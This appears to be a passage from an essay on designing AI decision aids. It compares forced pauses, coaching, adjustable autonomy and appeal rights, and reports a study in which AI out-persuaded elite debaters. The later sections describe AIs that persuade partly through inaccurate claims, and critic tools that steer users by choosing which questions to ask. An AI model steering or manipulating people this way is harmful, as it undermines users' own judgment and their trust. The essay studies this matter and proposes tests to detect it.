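The last reply is that forming one's own judgment is valuable in itself. Someone who works out her own view of a war or a religion can explain why she holds it and recognize what would change her mind. If she had accepted an AI's conclusion instead, she might be more likely to be right but less able to do either. This is a reason to offer people designs that help them think, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's objection to imposing them. The bakery's owner also shouldn't get a worse decision on his loan so that the loan officer can think independently.

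### What survives in each design

The table assumes that the AI is much more accurate than the user, who can't tell when it is wrong.

| Design | What happens to its effect on accuracy | What it can still protect |
|---|---|---|
| Forced pause | Turns harmful if it leads people to reject more right advice | A chance to reconsider what one wants |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Shrinks, and reverses if people defend their answers | Practice, and a record of whether the AI is still better |
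| Evidence without a verdict | Turns harmful, because it withholds good advice | Choices that depend on the user's values |
| Coaching | Matters less for decisions the AI can make | Skills the user wants to have |
| Adjustable autonomy | Turns harmful if people take back work they do worse | Choosing goals, and keeping some tasks for oneself |
| Readable plans | Shrinks as mistakes become rarer | Correcting a misunderstood request |
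| Right to contest | Shrinks, but may remain useful | New facts, and objections to the rule itself |

Forced pauses lose the most value as the AI improves. In the earlier loan example, a compulsory check stopped improving accuracy once the AI was right about 87% of the time. Plans and autonomy settings remain more useful because even a perfect AI travel agent needs to learn the user's preferences, such as the loan officer's preference for arriving the evening before.

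Appeals can still improve accuracy because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose an AI refuses 10,000 applications for a benefit and is right about 98% of them. If half of the 200 people it wrongly refused appeal, along with one in 20 of the rest, there are 590 appeals. The AI is wrong in 17% of these, compared with 2% of all refusals. To correct more errors than they introduce, reviewers need to be only about five times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one, instead of the 49 times they would need if they reviewed every refusal. They might achieve that if they see evidence the AI didn't, such as payslips.

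### When the critic is more persuasive than the user

A user who can't tell when an AI's answers are wrong may not be able to judge its objections either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rate it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours each and earned bonuses for persuading people.

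Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. People may need more than eight hours of coaching to learn from a system that outperforms them.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

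These AIs had instructions to persuade, so an AI told to help people reflect might steer them much less. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But this fading helps little if someone makes her decision the same day or talks to the same coach every morning.

A critic could also steer people without making a false claim or stating an opinion. Suppose an investment app asks its user what inflation will do to her savings, whether she will regret missing a rise in the market, and how long she can wait. Each question is reasonable. But if the app never asks about fees, she may buy its fund and feel that she has thought the decision through, when she has thought only about the considerations that favoured buying.

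Researchers could test whether an AI critic steers users by randomly assigning each user a critic with hidden instructions to favour one of two options. If the two groups made different choices, the critics would be steering them, even if users said they had made up their own minds.

Designers could also slow down the AI instead of the user. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation and lost its advantage over them. A slower critic would give users more time to examine each objection, but it would also supply fewer useful facts and would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater.
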